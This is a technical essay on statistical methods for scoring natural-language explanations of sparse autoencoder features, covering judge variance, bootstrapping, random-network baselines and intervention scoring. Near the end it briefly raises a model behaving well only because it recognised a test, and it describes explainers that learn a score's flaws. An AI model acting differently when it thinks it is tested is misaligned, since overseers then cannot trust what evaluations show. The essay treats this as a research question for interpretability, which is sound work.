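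If the judge answers immediately, without reasoning, the tester can use the probability it assigns to the right answer, which removes all the randomness in the answers. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always chooses its most likely answer, is not equivalent, because an item with a 51% chance of a right answer then always counts as right and one with a 49% chance always counts as wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that repeating questions cannot reduce.

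### Comparing explanations on the same items

To compare two explanations of the same feature, the judge should apply both to the same passages. Some passages are easy or hard with either explanation, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores.

Suppose the judge answers 100 items with each explanation.

| | Right with B | Wrong with B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with A | 72 | 8 |
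| Wrong with A | 2 | 18 |

Explanation A scores 80% and explanation B scores 74% on the same passages. The standard error of the six-point difference is 3.1 points, compared with 5.9 if they had been tested on different passages. Only the ten items with different outcomes help distinguish the explanations, and A had the better outcome on eight of them. Under an exact sign test, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, so even the paired result is only weak evidence for A.

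With many features, the tester can subtract B's score from A's on each one and calculate the standard error of the differences. If the two sets of scores have equal standard errors, this pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 50% when their correlation is 0.5 and by 80% when it is 0.8.

Pairing and averaging repeated answers also work well together. Wang estimates that without either technique, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

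Testers can pair results when they compare explainers, wordings or judges, but usually not when they compare SAEs, because a feature in one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

### Bootstrapping by feature

Some scores, such as a median or a rank correlation, have no simple formula for the standard error. A tester can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results. For a test with 500 features, the procedure is as follows.

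1. Pick 500 features at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the items of each chosen feature together and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval.

Resampling individual items would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions and keeps each question's paraphrases together. For a simple average, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the usual formula works.

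When two explainers have described the same features, each bootstrap resample should keep both results for each feature it draws, so that the comparison stays paired. Resampling features can't show how the score would change with another corpus or judge, because every resample uses the same corpus and judge.

### Features picked for high scores

Researchers often score many features and then study the highest-scoring ones. Those scores are likely to reflect chance as well as quality, so they will usually drop on new passages.

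Suppose a judge has a true accuracy of 70% on every one of 1,000 features. With ten items per feature, about 28 features will get a perfect score by chance. With 100 items, it is very unlikely that any feature will score even 90%.

When features really do differ, the expected result of a second test is

average + reliability × (first score − average)

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between features. With τ = 0.20 and σ = 0.45, reliability is 0.66 for ten items and 0.95 for 100. If the average is 70%, a feature with a perfect score on ten items should get about 90% on the next test.

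Choosing among explanations inflates scores in the same way. If a program writes five equally good explanations, tests each on a separate set of 100 items and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about five points too high on average.

The remedy is to make the selection on one set of passages and report the score on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring features and 20% for the final test.

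Testing many features also produces false discoveries. If 10,000 explanations are useless and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 500 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that neither reading examples by hand nor scoring explanations automatically controls the share of false discoveries.

### Rerunning the whole pipeline

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when a tester repeats the procedure with one choice altered. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for the much larger Apertus-8B, and tried to find about 250 active features for each experiment. With Gemini Flash as the judge throughout, they varied four choices:

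- the corpus: the Pile (mixed text like the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code;
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages from the 100 that activated a feature most;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the judge rates how well passages fit the explanation, and the score is high if the passages that fit are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

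For each choice, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, the same reliability coefficient as in the earlier paraphrase results. They treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.50 as poor. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
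| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

No score was reliable when the corpus or draw changed.

The ten highest-scoring features also changed from draw to draw. As a multiple of the overlap expected by chance, the overlap between two draws was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus for simulation, 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, 1.7 and 2.2 for purity, and 6.2 and 4.5 for fuzzing. With about 240 features, two random lists of ten share less than half a feature on average, so even twice that overlap is less than one feature. When only the wording changed, two top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features.

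The researchers then compared these four sources of variation with a fifth, the SAE's architecture. They tested a standard SAE and two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The table shows each source's share of the variance, again for Pythia and then Apertus.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
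| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

(Some figures in the paper's text differ from these. For example, in the text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance for simulation on Pythia.) The researchers conclude that pipeline choices matter more than architecture, and that differences between published scores may reflect the pipeline rather than the SAEs.

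### Did the draw change the explanation or the test?

With each new draw, the explainer wrote a new explanation from the new passages, and the judge then applied it to new passages too. A low coefficient could therefore mean that explanations vary, that the tests are too small, or both.

Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the test passages because the explanations hardly changed. The evidence is good for one Pythia feature, whose five explanations were nearly identical and all about algebraic equations, yet had simulation scores ranging from −0.18 to 0.73. Across all Pythia features, explanations from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, but this measure is too coarse to rule out important differences. Another feature's explanations had a similarity of 0.81 even though they ranged from titles and headings to assembly code.

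A crossed design would separate the two causes. The tester would score each of the five explanations on each of the five sets of passages, for 25 scores per feature. Differences between explanations on the same passages would come from the explanations, and differences between sets of passages for the same explanation would come from the test.

The small number of items probably explains much of the instability in detection. Each score came from ten positives and ten negatives. Within a draw, the features' scores averaged about 0.61, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Sampling 20 independent items would produce a spread of at least 0.06 even if all the features were equally easy to explain. The actual spread can be smaller because the judge's answers weren't independent, as it answered several passages in one reply. The low coefficients therefore don't show that detection is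 inherently unreliable. By the standard formula for repeated tests, averaging about 14 draws would raise the reliability on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.75, and Apertus would need about 39 draws to reach 0.75.

The sample size also helps explain why paraphrasing seemed to matter so little. The judge applied every paraphrase to the same passages, so a lucky set of passages raised all four scores together. A high coefficient in that row is evidence that paraphrasing has little effect, but not that a feature's score is accurate. Reliability also doesn't guarantee validity, since a clue present in every pipeline setting would raise the score every time.

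The simulation results have a stranger problem. The table shows the average score in each draw.

| Draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Each average covers more than 150 features, so lucky and unlucky passages should have mostly cancelled out. There is also no reason for chance to shift the averages of two unrelated models together. Something common to all the features in a draw must have caused the shifts. A shared random seed may have put strong and weak passages in the same order for every feature, and the judge's predictions may have depended on that order.

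Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, removing these shifts would raise the reliability of simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so individual scores would be unreliable even without them. But the shifts contradict the paper's statement that average scores are stable across most conditions. If one SAE were tested with draw 2 and another with draw 4, their average scores could differ by 0.6 for reasons unrelated to either SAE.

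The corpus results are also hard to interpret. A new corpus brings new passages and a new explanation, so it should change scores at least as much as a new draw from the same corpus. For detection on Apertus, however, reliability was 0.41 across corpora and 0.07 across draws. The corpus experiment used the ten passages with the strongest activations, while each draw in the other experiment took ten from the top 100. Many features activated too rarely to fill a pool of 100. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating passages in the Pile sample.

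### Is architecture really a small effect?

The comparison with architecture is weaker than it looks. The study scored the same features on different draws, so the variance for draws includes all the item-level error in individual scores. It couldn't match features between SAEs, so the variance for architecture reflects only differences in average scores, where most of that error cancels out. The figures for detection on Apertus fit this explanation: the variance of the three architectures' averages is about 0.0022 and the variance of individual features between draws is about 0.002, in line with their similar shares of 15% and 17%.

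Someone comparing SAEs needs to know how much average scores vary between draws. On Apertus, the average detection score ranged from 0.599 to 0.604 across the five draws, while BatchTopK scored 0.700 and Matryoshka 0.619. By that standard, architecture had a much larger effect than the draw.

Even so, the 0.08 advantage may not be real. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus, explainer and judge, averaged 0.69 to 0.70 in three of the experiments but 0.617 in the explainer experiment. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so some other difference between the experiments probably changed the score by as much as the apparent effect of architecture. This is better evidence for the researchers' warning about comparing results from different pipelines than their variance shares are.

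They recommend checking stability by repeating the evaluation with new draws and reporting the reliability coefficient and the overlap of the top features. This is a good check for anyone who wants to pick out individual features. For comparing SAEs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is more relevant, along with the results of several complete reruns.

### Averages over a thousand features

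Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new random seed each time. SAEBench's explanation test, described earlier, covers 1,000 random features, and its average score was stable, at 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. When every run used the same 1,000 features, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. This suggests most of the variance came from the choice of features, but the drop was smaller or absent on three other SAEs, and five runs are too few for a precise estimate.

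Chanin calculates the smallest difference between two SAEs that would be significant after one run each. Allowing for the uncertainty in a standard deviation s from five runs, it is 3.93s, or about 0.016. By the same method, averaging five runs of each SAE would lower it to about 0.006. (Chanin gives a multiplier of roughly 1.0 for five runs, but the printed formula gives about 1.5.)

These results are compatible with those of van der Ben and colleagues. Large errors in individual features' scores can nearly cancel out over 1,000 features.

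Even a repeatable average may not identify the better SAE design. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. In the explanation test, 16% of the variance came from differences between the versions, 11% from the training seed, and 72% from changes between checkpoints of the same training run. The highest-scoring version was not the same for all three seeds. More items or features would not solve this problem because the SAEs themselves differ between training runs, so a claim about a design needs several training runs of that design.

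### Stopping early

With ordinary significance tests, stopping as soon as the result seems clear makes false positives more likely. If a judge is only guessing and the tester checks for significance at the 5% level ten times during the test, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

With anytime-valid tests, a tester can check the results after every item. These tests use e-values, which *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines as non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a way to accumulate evidence by betting against the null hypothesis.

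For example, the null hypothesis might be that the judge does no better than guessing. The tester starts with one unit of money and multiplies the total by 1.4 after each right answer and by 0.6 after each wrong one. If the judge is guessing, the average multiplier is 1, so the tester can't expect to make a profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most one in 20, however long the test goes on. The tester can therefore stop at 20 units and reject guessing at the 5% level.

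A judge with 90% accuracy reaches 20 units after about 12 items on average, and one with 70% accuracy after about 36. The tester can also abandon a bad explanation at any point. The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses positives and negatives at random with equal probability and shows each item in a fresh context. Doing better than guessing is a low standard, but the tester can set the multipliers for a higher one. Multiplying by 1.125 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one tests whether accuracy exceeds 80%.

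When there are many features, the e-BH procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. Accepting k of K explanations with a limit of α requires each accepted explanation to have an e-value of at least K/(αk). For example, accepting 200 of 1,000 explanations with a 5% limit requires e-values of at least 100. The procedure remains valid when the results for different features are dependent, as they may be when features share passages.

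Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies these methods to SAE features. The test measures whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, not whether an explanation is right. It accepted six of 89 candidate features on a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives something in a sentence. Five of the six had published interpretations that matched the task.

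Early stopping works for a pass-or-fail decision but biases the score. With the first set of multipliers, the test can stop after nine right answers in a row, giving a measured accuracy of 100% even if the true accuracy is 80%. To report a score as well, the tester should retest the accepted explanations on a fixed number of new items.

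## Whether a high score means a correct explanation

Suppose the explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" scores 95% after a tester has used hard negatives, removed the clues, fixed the judge and collected enough items. People might take that score as support for any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The explanation predicts activations on the tested texts | the score itself |
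| It predicts activations on other texts | new passages, including kinds that the first test lacked |
| It singles out this feature | comparisons with other features, since many can share a label |
| It states what the feature does in the model's computation | changes to the feature, and measurements of the output |

Only the claim about the tested texts follows directly from the score. A feature could fire on exactly the uses of "stop" that the explanation describes and still have no effect on the model's output if later layers don't use it.

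### The 2023 audit of high-scoring neurons

An early audit showed that a high-scoring explanation can be far from correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They tested each explanation on two new sets of sentences.

To look for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. If the explanation was right, the neuron should have fired on all of them. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

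The explanations had the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier, with an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Some neurons did not fire on words that fit their explanations, such as a "Thursday" for "days of the week" and "magenta" for "color-related words". Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A weak correlation is unsurprising because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, but it means that a higher score in that range was no reason to trust an explanation more.

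The audit may be slightly harsh, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's explainer was given only the strongest activations. Some explanations are also too vague to grade. Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is vague in the same way.

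The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers in the way the explanations suggest. They used tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense or naming a capital. The procedure for capitals was roughly as follows.

1. Run the model on "The capital of Canada is", which it completes with "Ottawa".
2. Run it on the same sentence about another country, and record the activations of neurons whose explanations mention places.
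3. Run the Canadian sentence again with the recorded activations in place of the originals.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the other country's capital.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but much worse than a simple method that picked neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

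These explanations were therefore almost useless for deciding which neurons to edit. They may still be right about which inputs activate a neuron, since a network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons that each respond to it but contribute very little. These results cover only GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and newer explainers and SAE features may do better.

### Random networks and partly random autoencoders

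If a high score showed that a feature was part of what a model had learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models but replaced each token's usual vector with a new random one every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

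Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE and judged them using fuzzing. On the largest model, the AUCs for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. On the smaller models, the random networks scored further below the trained ones. The control's low scores suggest that the judge was not relying on where the marks were placed.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. In their most successful variant, each unit's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored 200 features from each with a detection test of 50 positives and 50 random negatives. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained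 ones. For one design, BatchTopK, the detailed results give 0.88 and 0.90, respectively.

These figures come from a single run. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two samples of 200 features would have a standard error of 0.01, so a gap of two or three points may well be real. But that gap is small for a comparison between a trained SAE and one that is supposed to be partly random.

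A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training (1 − 0.8²), and the encoder, which determines when each unit fires, was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The detection test could therefore distinguish random activation patterns from learned ones, but it could barely detect whether the directions had moved far from where they started.

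### A correct explanation of an uninteresting feature

High-scoring explanations of random networks may well be correct. Even in a random network, the token "stop" normally starts as the same vector each time, and the random layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can then learn a unit that fires on "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" correctly predicts that unit's activations, even though the unit doesn't come from training the network.

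Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data support it. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features there respond to more abstract things. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

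Entropy can't replace the explanation score, because the control's features also had high entropy, even though they meant nothing. The two measures are more useful together, because a feature that fires on many different tokens and still has a high-scoring explanation is more likely to reflect something the network learned.

A trained network and a random one can also get equal scores even when their features differ. If the trained network's features are more complex, they are harder to explain, so the same score may represent a greater achievement. The random baselines are therefore a reason not to use average scores to show that an SAE has found what a model learned, but they are much less informative about whether a particular explanation is correct.

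### Checks with known answers

Testing whether a score rewards correct explanations requires cases where the correct explanation is already known. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, for example, uses neurons in the final layer of image classifiers, since each represents a known class. The study scores the correct explanation and many wrong ones for every neuron, then measures how well the scores rank the correct neuron-explanation pairs above the wrong ones. It uses average precision, where 1 is perfect and random scores would give about 0.

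The study's planted errors either halve the cases that a correct explanation covers or double them by adding random ones. A score passes on a neuron if the error lowers it by more than 0.001. The table shows averages over several vision and language settings.

| Score | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Average precision on known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
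| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random passages | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual scores for detection and fuzzing, often stay high even when an explanation is too broad, because features are rare. The half-precise explanation in the section on difficulty wrongly matched only about one text in 10,000, so its balanced accuracy in ordinary text drops only from 1 to 0.99995, while its F1 drops to 0.67 and its correlation to 0.71.

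The study concludes that nobody should rely on balanced accuracy or AUC alone. This holds for random samples of text, but hard negatives can fix the problem. The study used random, meaningless errors, but replacing them with real categories, such as using "animal" in place of "dog", gave nearly identical results.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient, as the study acknowledges. A drop of 0.001 is enough to pass, but noise in a real test would hide a drop that small. The checks also plant errors by changing labels directly, without a judge reading anything. To check a whole test, the tester has to plant the error in the explanation's wording, for example by changing "'stop' after 'won't'" to "any 'stop'", and run the judge again.

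Even when the true features are known, a reconstruction score can fail to show how many of them an SAE has recovered. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

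Each kind of check requires something different from a valid explanation score.

| Check | What a valid score should do |
|---|---|
| Feature with a known rule | Give the exact rule a higher score than any near miss |
| Explanation with a planted error | Fall, and fall further as the error grows |
| Explanation that belongs to another feature | Fall to the chance level, unless the two features behave alike |
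| Tokens without consistent vectors | Stay near chance |
| Network with random weights | Stay high for simple features that the explanations describe correctly |

The last row means that a tester who wants to know whether training produced a feature needs another measure as well.

### Why activations don't settle effects

Imagine two networks that each have features u and v. In both networks, u and v fire on the same texts. The first network uses u to choose its next word and ignores v, while the second uses v and ignores u. Their outputs are the same on every text, and any test based on activations gives an explanation of u the same score in both. But setting u to zero changes the output of only the first network.

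Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. They define the approximate effect of an intervention as

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output F is to each activation. Ordinary texts reveal how the output behaves only for combinations of activations that occur in them. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction that those texts never explore, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

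In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations selected 39 features as relevant to the task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients predicted the direction of a feature's effect in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear fit to the activations did so in only 17 to 35%. The linear fit probably scored below 50% in part because it uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for features that fire earlier.

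Guo and colleagues study methods for finding features, not written explanations. The same limit applies to explanations, though, because one that predicts every activation perfectly gives a reader no more information than the activations themselves.

### Scoring explanations of effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. No simple description fits the texts that activate it, and its explanation scored only 0.6 in detection.

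For such features, they introduced intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A judge model then reads each continuation, and the tester records the probability that it assigns to the explanation z. The score is

S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the log-probability of "words about reputation" is −23 after the normal text and −20 after the changed text, the difference is 3, so the intervention made the explanation about 20 times as likely. The tester needs to compare interventions of equal strength, because turning up a feature far enough can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

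Intervention scores were higher for features from a trained SAE than for those from a random one, especially with stronger interventions, and higher for explanations written for a feature than for random explanations. They also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features with low fuzzing scores may have a clear effect that fuzzing can't detect. But on another test based on interventions, in which researchers edit a model's facts through its SAE features, Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random SAEs scored about as well as trained ones (0.73 and 0.72).

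Intervention scoring compares changed text with normal text, so a roughly correct explanation can score well. For example, the explanation "positive words about people" would also become more likely if the model wrote about good reputations. A tester could make this a stricter discrimination test by showing a judge the explanation and asking which of two continuations came from this feature.

| Part of the test | Explanation of inputs | Explanation of effects |
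|---|---|---|
| Positive | text that activates the feature | text written with the feature turned up |
| Easy negative | random text | text written normally |
| Hard negative | text that activates only a neighbouring feature | text written with a neighbouring feature turned up equally far |
| Typical clue | number or position of marks | garbled or repetitive writing |

Hard negatives matter even more here than in an ordinary detection test. If the only negative is normal text, a judge can often pick the changed text because it reads strangely, regardless of the explanation.

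### Predicting the result of an edit

An explanation can also be about a whole model's behaviour instead of one feature. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by whether they help a judge predict the effect of editing the prompt.

In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30 responses, so the names were misleading the model. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference.

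Each edit becomes a yes-or-no item. The judge reads the original conversation, a description of the behaviour and its frequency, and a description of the edit. It estimates the probability that the edit changes the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. An item counts as a positive if the measured change was at least 50 points and as a negative if it was at most 15, which leaves out borderline cases. The negatives are hard because an AI investigator selected each of these edits as promising enough to try. The model that describes the edits has no access to their results, so its wording can't reveal the answer.

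The researchers gave some judges one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and an SAE lists active features with their explanations from Neuronpedia. The table shows AUCs on 1,294 items.

| Judge | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
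|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the judges, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini's performance. Without the column for the conversation alone, an AUC of 0.81 with SAE explanations would have looked like a success.

The tools did change the judges' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on positives and rose from 74% to 81% on negatives. Its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, but its criterion shifted towards answering "no effect". The tool would have looked seriously harmful in a test with only positives and helpful in one with only negatives.

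The null result doesn't show that the SAE explanations were wrong about what activates each feature. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the judge could already see both in the conversation. The judge needed the link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated explicitly for only three of 479 positives.

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post that summarizes the study, adds that the test is a stand-in for the cases that matter most. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so interpretability tools would be more valuable for questions where no clean edit exists, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The post still concludes that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence.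 That seems right, because if a tool doesn't help on cases people can check, they need other evidence before trusting it on cases they can't.

### Explainers trained to raise the score

If a computer can calculate a score, developers can train an explainer to increase it. He et al. first trained their explainer to imitate existing explanations. They then ran two rounds of preference training, in which the explainer learned to favour explanations with higher scores based on the feature's activations. On features from Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained only by imitation did worst on all three measures. Its explanations tended to be too broad, and in the paper's examples, the later rounds narrowed them to what actually triggered the features.

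Both this and the earlier finding that the same explainer rarely gave similar descriptions to dissimilar features are encouraging. But an explainer trained on a score also learns any mistakes in the test. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of passages when it applies the short explanation "any 'stop'". When it applies the longer, exact explanation, it errs on 5% of passages that contain "stop" and 1% of the rest.

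| Negatives used for the reward | "any 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages without "stop" | 99% | 97% |
| Half random, half other uses of "stop" | 74.5% | 96% |

With random negatives, the wrong explanation gets the higher reward, so training would push the explainer towards it. A human tester might notice that "any 'stop'" is too broad and ignore a two-point difference, but an optimizer would be influenced by such differences across thousands of features.

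The choice of judge can distort training in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour by imitating the investigator's reports, without rewarding any score. They then gave the explanations to five judges, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest judges but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Before this training, the models' explanations had helped none of the judges. A developer who rewarded explanations for helping a weak judge would therefore have encouraged ones that mislead a stronger judge.

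The same models did much better when trained to predict the effects of edits directly, with a yes or no, and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus on new cases. The training data evidently contained useful information about the models' behaviour, but little of it appeared in the written explanations in a form that helped a good judge.

A tester can estimate how much of an improvement is specific to the reward by rescoring the explanations with a judge, a corpus and kinds of negative that were not used in training. If an explainer gains ten points with its training judge but only four with people and with a model from another family, the other six probably come from wording that suits the training judge. Tests on interventions also help, as long as they stay out of the reward, because an explainer rewarded for passing them can learn their weaknesses too.
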